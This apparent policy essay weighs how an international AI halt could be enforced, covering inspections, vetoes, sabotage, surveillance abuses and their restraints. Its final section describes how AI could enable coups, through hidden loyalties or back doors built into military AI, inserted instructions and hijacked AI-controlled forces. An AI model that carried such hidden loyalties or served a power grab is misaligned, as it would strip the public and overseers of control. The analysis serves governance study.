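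The accused power can therefore block its own inspection, since the articles on the council and on inspections don't require it to recuse itself. It can also reject the proposed inspectors, because both the accuser and the accused have to approve them, and it can veto a finding that it broke the agreement. Either council member could protect an ally in the same way. The council would have very little authority over the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, though it would have a lot over countries like Brazil or Kenya.

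Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Their draft also lets any member request one, but requires a unanimous vote before it can take place.

That vote seems to do more harm than good, because the draft has other protections against spying by inspectors. It allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, both sides approve the inspectors, and the inspectors may report only what concerns the agreement. The council could let each of its members demand, say, five of the 20 without a vote. China could then refuse an inspection only by openly breaking the agreement. The United States would have to accept the same rule, and might have to admit Chinese-approved inspectors to a military site.

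The cap of 20 inspections a year would make violations easier to hide. If analysts narrowed the search to 60 equally suspicious buildings, inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of visiting the right one that year. A government with something to hide could also approve every request to inspect a harmless building until the year's allowance ran out.

Proof of a violation doesn't guarantee a penalty. Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia vetoed Security Council action against it.

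### What independent intelligence adds

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need the suspected country's approval from "national technical means", such as satellites, which need little or no access. The MIRI draft relies heavily on national technical means. Members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, so either can reach its own conclusion without a vote. Other members are not guaranteed this information and would often have to trust what either country told them.

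National intelligence has helped the IAEA, for instance by revealing Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, but it has also missed a great deal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons while running a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies badly underestimated the programme's size until defectors described it. A secret AI project with 2,000 chips would need far fewer people.

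False suspicions are as much of a problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings with unusual power use, and one of them contains a hidden cluster. Analysts have a 90% chance of flagging that building and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent one. They would flag about 11 buildings, and each would have only about an 8% chance of containing the cluster.

Eleven inspections would settle the matter and fit within the yearly cap. If the accused country vetoes them, the accuser must either ignore the evidence or act against buildings that are probably being used legitimately. An innocent country that uses its veto also loses the easiest way to clear its name.

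### How many votes each power should require

A larger council could decide by majority instead of consensus. The next table assumes ten members who judge the evidence independently. Each has an 80% chance of voting for action if the accusation is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

| Votes needed | Chance of acting on a true accusation | Chance of acting on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 32% |
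| 6 of 10 | 97% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 11% | About 1 in 10 million |

These percentages are oversimplified because real governments vote with their allies. Still, requiring unanimity prevents nearly all mistaken action and also most justified action. Vetoes guard against abuse by letting one government block action, which also slows enforcement.

The number of votes needed to approve an action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Inspections should need few votes, since an unnecessary one wastes a few days and may expose some secrets, but force should need many because an unnecessary air strike could start a war.

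Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs both council members' approval, but any single member of the agreement may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto criticism of its own attack.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that written rules make some limits possible. Under their rules, force is a last resort. The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or change the regime. These limits are worth having, since states already possess the weapons, but they don't justify making an inspection harder to authorise than an air strike. The other members also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, which leaves a wrongly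 accused country with few allies.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Supporters of mutual sabotage think a treaty would be ineffective without a threat of force, because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Large data centres are easy to damage, so a rival could begin with hacking, then disrupt the chip supply, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre or its power plant. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead, and they would not need to agree on an inspector or a vote.

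Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Yet in September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents still agreed that Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Sabotage seems to have delayed the programme without settling the dispute.

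Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, which makes mistakes much more dangerous. Suppose a transformer burns out at a Chinese data centre during an important training run. If China expects American sabotage, it may blame the United States and damage an American data centre in return. The United States would see this as an unprovoked attack, because it knows it did nothing.

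The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to bury their data centres or split them up, which makes later inspections harder. It does little about small clusters, because a state can't threaten a target it hasn't found. It also gives no say to countries that can't carry out an attack.

If either council member vetoed an inspection under the MIRI draft, its accuser would have much the same choices: sanctions, sabotage or nothing. The draft would still improve on bare threats, because declared chips would already be in monitored facilities and each government would know much more about what the other had.

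### Countries that stay out

A chip coalition could put a lot of pressure on non-members. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, it would deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines, ban imports of their AI services, and disrupt or sabotage prohibited research. It could also impose sanctions and visa bans. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost.

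Denying developers chips slows them down. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, relaying a Reuters report, describes the effects of the American rules of November 2026. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rules could delay it until early 2027 or later. Its rival Moonshot expects the gap between large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Both companies face possible delays, but they can look for chips in Europe or at home.

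A country that already has 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI limit without buying anything. The coalition would have to persuade it to join, wait for its chips to wear out, or use force. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that countries with many chips join.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that defies a weapons treaty. The example is discouraging, because North Korea endured the sanctions and kept its nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only a handful of other countries have built a bomb since it began. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

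Much of the burden of enforcement would fall on people who have no plans to build a prohibited AI system. A hospital or university in a non-member country could lose access to new AI chips because its government had refused to sign. Some cooperative places could not join in the usual way. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

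### Would this be a world government?

Only a single dominant power would hold all four powers. The other designs leave armies, taxes and most laws with separate states, so none creates a world government in the ordinary sense.

For most countries, though, the MIRI draft would come close to one in the narrow field of AI. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and the changes would bind every member. Other members could make recommendations, which the council would have to consider but could reject. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

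An agency with more voting members would give smaller countries more influence, but the great powers might not accept it. Pooled computing would give small countries the power to stop the large ones, but it would also put most of the world's advanced chips under one institution, which somebody might capture.

Enforcement probably doesn't require a world government as long as dangerous training needs large clusters, since a few governments can monitor those clusters and threaten each other over them. If one laptop were enough for dangerous training, enforcers would need both of Bostrom's remedies, preventive policing and strong global governance.

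### What governments have agreed

The United States and China are still far from any of these arrangements. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

In September Trump and Xi met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By mid-November the channel was not yet operating, according to VOA, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

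The channel could be useful even without inspections. If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick call might prevent China from treating an accident as an attack. But each government would choose what to report, and neither could check whether the other had left something out.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI stays under human control. BigGo Finance's *US,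 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly than Bessent did, so it deserves some caution.

A promise to involve humans in strike decisions would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count chips, but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a strike or just approved it when the software recommended it. The promise also doesn't limit AI training. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any form of global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

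American companies have accepted some checks at home. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under their September accord with the White House, the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and their boards are to review compliance by the end of January. Auditors hired by the companies would give a rival government much less assurance than inspectors it trusts.

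Researchers are more hopeful about cooperation than these agreements might suggest. Shih and colleagues, whose paper appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, think governments could turn broad AI goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. But they present this as preparation for more capable AI, and they want public authorities and companies to help work out what is practical.

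Foreign inspections in China have some precedent, since the IAEA already inspects there alongside Chinese nuclear authorities, as *Local detours on a narrow path* notes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. A modest version might let a few foreign inspectors into one civilian data centre in each country, which would still go further than anything the two presidents announced in Shenzhen.

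## How surveillance powers have been misused, and what restrains them

A government that admits foreign inspectors has to trust them to look only for what the agreement covers, and the closest precedent for such inspections ended badly.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission borrowed experts and equipment from governments and relied heavily on American intelligence to find hidden sites. It achieved a great deal, including pressing Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme.

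The units that hid Iraq's weapons records also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein. From 1996, UNSCOM inspectors used radio scanners to listen to these units, with the approval of UNSCOM's head. A recording might reveal where a lorry full of documents was going or where Saddam was sleeping, and the governments that helped decode the recordings could use either kind of information.

American agencies also used the commission to spy on Iraq without its knowledge, according to Barton Gellman's *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.*, published in The Washington Post in March 1999. UNSCOM had put cameras at suspected weapons sites and used radio relays to send the pictures to Baghdad. American technicians hid equipment in the relays, and this equipment picked up the Iraqi army's communications. Gellman relied largely on unnamed officials, so some details are uncertain, but Scott Ritter, one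 of the commission's senior inspectors, also accused Washington of using the inspections for espionage.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed it, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. Espionage was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying became public, but it gave Iraq a good argument for refusing. Without inspections, American intelligence agencies became convinced that Iraq had weapons it no longer possessed.

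UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The MIRI draft would instead send information unfiltered to the United States and China, giving each country's intelligence services detailed knowledge of the other's computing industry. A safer rule might be to share chip counts and alarms automatically, and anything else only when a government can explain why it needs it.

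### Improper searches under Section 702

A court, Congress and several watchdogs have examined Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which makes it an unusually well-documented case. Congress passed it in 2008 to legalise a wiretapping programme that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). It requires American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad whom the intelligence agencies select. A court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier.

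If an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too. FBI staff can then use the American's name, phone number or email address to search the messages the bureau holds. They don't need a warrant, but they must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI broke this rule. From about 2016, reviewers found growing numbers of improper searches, many by staff who fundamentally misunderstood the rule. One tool ran many search terms as a single batch, so one mistake could cause many violations. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its software and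 retrained its staff, but reviewers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, officials had searched without good grounds for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

FBI searches for Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that 98.6% of searches for Americans followed the rules after Congress tightened them in April 2024. At that rate, about 100 of the 2025 searches would be improper. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread abuse appeared to have ended, but it had reviewed only one year and would not predict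 that the improvement would last.

These figures cover only what the agencies log as searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filtering tools that analysts use to process the collected messages, according to a New York Times report cited by The American Prospect (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* explains that staff could use these tools to narrow a broad search to particular people, including Americans, without logging a new search. Nobody would then audit the search or include it in the yearly count. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

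Critics' figures also need some care. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator complained of more than 23,000 warrantless searches of Americans' calls, texts and emails in one year. That figure matches the sum of three totals that ODNI gives for 2025, but 8,328 of those searches covered only metadata, such as who contacted whom. The speech's more worrying claim is that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern politicians, journalists and religious leaders, more than tripled in 2025.

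### Effects on people nobody suspects

Surveillance can do harm even if the watchers obey every rule, because people behave differently when they think somebody is watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the revelations as a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles over 32 months, on terrorism-related subjects drawn from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Visits had been rising before the revelations, but then fell immediately by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison, and continued to decline. Less sensitive articles didn't show the same pattern.

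Reading these articles was legal, so the people who stopped probably included many who were curious and had done nothing wrong. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The sudden drop is better evidence of fear than the long decline, because part of the decline may be readers switching to phones. Phone visits were growing in those years, and the available traffic counts generally left them out.

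In East Germany, the effects of surveillance seem to have outlasted the surveillance. By the end, the Stasi, the secret police, had nearly 190,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines their legacy by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited, so two similar counties could have very different numbers of informers. Comparing counties without regard to location could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

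After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves. The comparison would fail if district governments also differed in other ways that affected these outcomes, such as how they ran local industry, and statistical checks can't fully rule this out. A register of data centres also has little in common with people informing on their coworkers to the secret police. The study is most relevant to Scher and colleagues' suggestion that leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic duty. Its findings would be a reason to ask for reports about equipment but never about people's opinions, and to avoid paying for each accusation.

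Evidence from China suggests that facial recognition helps governments suppress protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues, combined almost three million government purchase contracts with records of local unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. To test whether the technology reduced later protests, the researchers used the weather, which affects how many people go out to protest. Weather that usually led to protests led to fewer in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including commercial products.

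The protest records came from news reports, so they may omit protests that journalists couldn't report. A local government that buys cameras may also tighten control in other ways. Even so, the study suggests that effective surveillance gives officials and companies a reason to keep it, whatever its original justification.

### Keeping a power to its purpose

Function creep, the use of a surveillance power for purposes other than the one that justified it, can be legal. In April 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking, and a year later the court let the agencies use Section 702 for it. The 2024 law also allowed searches to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Drug deaths are a serious reason to extend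 a surveillance power, but both changes took the programme beyond the response to terrorism it grew out of.

The obvious restraint is a law that names the permitted purpose and bans all others. Two pandemic apps suggest that this can help. Singapore's government promised in 2020 that data from its TraceTogether app would be used for tracing infections. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and a minister confirmed that they had used it in a murder case. A new law then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Australia passed a law within weeks of its app's launch that banned most uses of the data other than contact tracing, with prison terms of up to five years. The country's intelligence watchdog later found that agencies had collected some of the data incidentally, but it found no evidence that they had decrypted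 or used it. These are only two countries, and the Australian app was so little use that perhaps nobody wanted its data.

Exceptions can weaken a ban. Since 2024 the FBI has generally been barred from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, but it may do so to meet a duty to disclose evidence in court. Searches for Americans under that exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI attributes such changes to the number and type of court cases, and it may well be right, but an auditor should still check these searches before most others.

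Legislators can also repeal a ban when they want the data badly enough. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could add new purposes by themselves. Requiring a large majority of all members to approve any new purpose would be a stronger protection.

### Warrants

A warrant rule addresses searches made without specific suspicion, such as the search for 19,000 campaign donors, by requiring officials to show a judge why they suspect a particular person or place before they look. In a case described in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal trial court in New York held that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American, even if it collected the data lawfully. The agencies still don't generally require a warrant for these searches, so there is no direct evidence of what such a rule would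 do.

Under a weaker rule from 2024, FBI staff must get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for an American. Witnesses told the Office of the Inspector General that that year's reforms had helped to reduce improper searches. Several were also very worried that staff were now avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a serious threat. An authority looking for a dangerous AI system would face the same problem and have much less time to get approval.

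Judges who approve surveillance usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved every application. But they do sometimes refuse. In February 2025 the surveillance court turned down the first plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the rules for handling Americans' information weren't strict enough. It approved a revised plan in April.

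Officials can also avoid needing a judge's approval by buying personal data from commercial brokers. In Mother Jones, Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compares this to a policeman paying your landlord to let him into your apartment.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the proposed American rule would protect only Americans. Searches for anyone else would still need no warrant. An international authority would have to decide which judges could protect a student in Nairobi from a search that officials in Washington or Beijing had requested.

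### Audits, published records and outside scrutiny

Audits defend against abuse that the victims can't see. The record of Section 702 is fairly good evidence that they work, since the Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the FBI's past violations and prompting the reforms. The Justice Department now has 180 days to audit each search that the FBI identifies as concerning an American.

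But auditors need staff and independence. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director. Audits are also weak if they depend on self-reporting. In a review of a different FBI power, GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau relied on staff to report their own violations. The FBI itself thought this probably led to an undercount.

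The filter tools expose a more basic weakness, because auditing every logged search doesn't help if analysts can search without creating a log. For AI enforcement, auditors would have to examine what the monitoring software can do, and the system would have to record every access automatically in a form its operators couldn't alter.

Published records let outsiders notice changes, such as the 30% rise in Section 702 targets, but they are useful only if the counting rules are clear. The FBI counts a batch of 50 search terms as 50 searches for Americans even if only one term concerns an American. This can make its yearly total too high, while unlogged searches can make it too low.

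Governments can also withhold the most important records. In April, Senator Wyden's office announced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* that two leading senators had agreed to press for publication of the March ruling. They asked for it to be published within 15 days. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, it was still unpublished in early December, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law.

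Journalists, campaigners and voters can pressure a government in ways its own auditors can't. After Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. In November 2026 voters in several American cities chose to remove street cameras made by the company Flock, or to require public approval for new ones, Mother Jones reports. But people can't see a filter on an intelligence agency's server the way they can see a street camera, and they learned about the phone records only because Snowden leaked secret documents. The United States charged him with espionage for the leak. An enforcement authority that wants useful scrutiny would have to protect people who expose its own abuses as well as those who expose secret data centres.

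### Sharing the keys

An official who can open a database without anyone else's approval can easily abuse it. Engineers can prevent this by splitting the encryption key into, say, five parts held by different people and requiring any three of them to unlock the data. They could protect the command that disables a chip in the same way.

Suppose three of five key holders must approve a request, and each has a 10% chance of going along with an improper one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is 0.9%. If all five take orders from the same president, it may be close to 10%. Key holders therefore need different employers and preferably different governments, and none should be able to dismiss another.

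The mathematics is reliable, but there is little evidence from real surveillance systems. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while allowing the police to listen with a warrant. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, but both belonged to the executive branch. The following year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way for users to keep the encryption but block police access. Few people bought the chips, so nobody learned whether the two agencies would have refused an improper request.

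### Expiry dates

If a power expires unless legislators renew it, officials have to keep defending it. Section 702's deadlines have worked this way. Congress imposed the 2024 reforms when it renewed the law for two years, although it also broadened the law to cover drug trafficking.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that court orders issued under the section remain valid until their own expiry dates, and the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites a calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Two senior senators also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

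Administration officials want the outgoing Congress to renew the law before January, when a Democratic majority that would probably demand stronger warrant rules takes over. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill. An expiry date is evidently more likely to make lawmakers negotiate than to end the surveillance.

Letting AI enforcement powers lapse could also be dangerous. If inspections stopped automatically every two years without a renewal vote, a government that wanted to cheat could delay the vote. As a compromise, basic chip counts could continue while intrusive powers, such as access to model files, expired unless members renewed them. Monitoring equipment would also need an expiry date, because a government could keep using a camera or a network tap after the legal authority for it had ended.

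### Showing the watcher less

Most of these restraints are meant to control people who already have the data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, discusses how to give them less data. A sniffer dog, for example, can detect explosives in a suitcase without anyone seeing the owner's clothes.

Trask and colleagues explain why misuse is hard to prevent when data is shared in the ordinary way. Someone who receives a copy of a file can use it for anything. Useful facts also come bundled with others, so a person who shows a driving licence to prove their age reveals their address too. And if a supervisor needs the same data to check on the watcher, the supervisor could misuse it and needs oversight as well.

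Their framework has five parts, which a chip inspection can illustrate:

| Part | Question for a chip inspection |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can software check a data centre's logs without inspectors reading them? |
| Output privacy | Can inspectors work out secrets from the answer? |
| Input verification | Are the logs genuine and complete? |
| Output verification | Did the software run the agreed check correctly? |
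| Flow governance | Who can change the check, and who sees the answer? |

If all five worked, inspectors could confirm that no training run had exceeded the limit but would learn very little else. A later government would have no large archive to search.

The evidence so far comes mostly from small pilots. Even a fully private calculation gives a false answer if the log is false. Flow governance seems the hardest part, because cryptography can require five governments to approve a new question but can't stop all five from approving a bad one.

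### Confining a register and a scanner

The table applies the same restraints to two systems that an authority might build. One is a register of large data centres that lists their locations, owners and chips. The other is software that scans every personal device for banned models.

| Restraint | Register of large data centres | Scan of personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | The data has few other uses | A new list of targets gives the scanner a new purpose |
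| Warrant | Inspectors can seek one for a named site | Scanning starts before anyone is a suspect |
| Audit | Auditors can visit a sample of sites and recount the chips | Auditors must check software on billions of devices |
| Shared keys | Several governments can guard the register | They can guard the target list, but local officials may order another |
| Expiry | Officials can delete the file, and it goes out of date anyway | The software may stay installed, and an update can revive it |
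| Public scrutiny | Owners have lawyers and can see the inspectors | Most owners can't tell what the software looks for |

A corrupt official could sell the register to a company's rivals, and an enemy could use it to choose targets for bombing or sabotage. A government might also threaten a data centre's owner with endless inspections to get a favour. But an official who stole the whole register would learn nothing about most people's politics, health or friends. Learning those things would require collecting different data, which other people would have a chance to notice and oppose.

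Once a scanner has access to private files, repurposing it takes much less work than building a new one, as happened with China's Green Dam software. Outsiders may also take over a surveillance tool. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister, for months.

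The register is also far easier to audit. With about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, auditors could check them all within a decade by visiting 50 a year. If there were five billion phones and computers, checking the same share would mean examining 500 million a year, which would itself intrude on their owners.

The register keeps this advantage only while it covers large sites and holds little more than equipment records. If officials lowered the threshold to a single chip, the register would contain individuals' names and home addresses. If they added the prompts that users send to each data centre, it would hold many of the same secrets as the devices themselves.

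## Whether the enforcement system could entrench a tyranny

The FBI's improper searches under Section 702 eventually came to light, and Congress tightened the rules. A tyranny is entrenched when such correction is no longer possible, because voters, judges, rebels and foreign armies can no longer remove or restrain the rulers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

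### How tyrannies have ended

In a 2005 Econlib post about his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people once Stalin was dead, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. If regimes like these are bound to decay, totalitarianism isn't much of a global risk. But if their short lives were a matter of luck, a later regime could learn from their mistakes.

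Caplan thinks succession is the key to whether a tyranny lasts, because it needs new leaders who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime also has to let its future leaders see how those countries work, or it will fall dangerously far behind. Seeing this makes some of them lose their faith. He concludes that the great dangers are movement towards world government and technology that helps with succession.

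Rulers have also fallen because their own forces refused to save them. When Soviet hardliners seized power in August 1991, the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops didn't storm the Russian parliament. In Romania in 1989 the army changed sides, and soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu three days after he fled the capital.

| How rulers fall | What could prevent it | Enforcement power that would help |
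|---|---|---|
| People revolt | Finding the organisers early | Monitoring of personal devices |
| Soldiers or officials refuse orders | Replacing them with machines | Advanced AI that only the enforcer has |
| A successor changes course | Controlling who succeeds, or what they can change | Advanced AI, perhaps, if it watched the candidates or kept carrying out a dead ruler's orders |
| A foreign rival defeats them or sets a better example | Having no rivals | A single global authority, or a way to switch off other countries' chips |

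Bostrom makes some of these points against his own proposals. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and total surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, he writes, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

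Libertarians make a similar case against world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasises that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't move somewhere else. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that no rival could overthrow a global tyranny or show its subjects a freer society, but it puts the chance of global totalitarianism at far below 50% within a century or two of a world government forming.

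One reader of Caplan's post replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. This is a fair point about world government in general, but a global limit on AI would provide another excuse. Officials could always say that the emergency continued, because no search can prove that nobody has a hidden AI project.

MIRI's agreement would leave foreign rivals much more able to check a tyranny than a world government would, because the United States and China would keep their own armies and vetoes. This check fails if the two governments decide to protect each other, for instance by treating each other's exiled dissidents as suspected AI developers.

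### An enforcer with the only advanced AI

Every ruler so far has needed many people's cooperation, so people can bring a government down by refusing to cooperate. AI able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials would reduce that dependence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts the existing political and military authorities and is then no longer constrained by checks and balances.

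*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or one group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, write propaganda and find legal weak points in a constitution. In the extreme case, a single person might have the help of millions of superintelligent systems.

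Outsiders could also take over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, back doors, instructions inserted by insiders, and hacking as possible ways. An ordinary cyberattack on an army disables its weapons, but one on AI-controlled forces could give the attacker control of them.

A global limit could make exclusive access last much longer. In an open race the leader is probably only months ahead of its rivals. If everyone else obeyed a ban while the enforcer secretly continued, the lead would grow every year. With a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, after five years the enforcer would get 243 times as much out of the same chips as anyone who had stopped. (A small secret team would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry does now.)

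The MIRI draft doesn't exempt the enforcers from its limits on AI. The limits bind governments too, and the two great powers would watch each other. But pressure for an exemption seems likely, because officials hunting for hidden copies of AI models would ask for better AI to find them, and armies would ask for it too.

The danger could also return when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be a globally monitored AI development project. If there were only one such project, whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. They recommend sharing AI capabilities among several independent parties, but that would give more people access to dangerous systems.

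Repression doesn't need superintelligence, though. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, including democracies. Their common features include overreliance on automation, large centralised stores of data, the merging of civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight. These features don't depend on accurate or advanced AI. The models that MIRI would leave in use could already read intercepted messages for a secret police force.

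### Which powers matter most

A chip register would give a ruler little information or power that most states don't already have. Tax offices know who owns the data centres, grid operators know how much electricity the centres use, and the police can already enter them. The register would mainly add details of data centres in other countries.

The MIRI draft requires small clusters to be moved into larger facilities. This is riskier than listing them, because someone attempting a coup could then seize much of a country's computing power by occupying a few buildings. Scher and colleagues write that an authoritarian government could abuse several parts of their plan, including this centralisation, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers.

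Remote shut-off of AI chips would mainly threaten other countries. It can't be used to find dissidents, but it would give whoever controls it more power over rival countries as their armies and hospitals came to rely on AI. Those countries could normally respond by making chips that can't be shut off remotely, but an agreement that controls chip factories would make that very hard.

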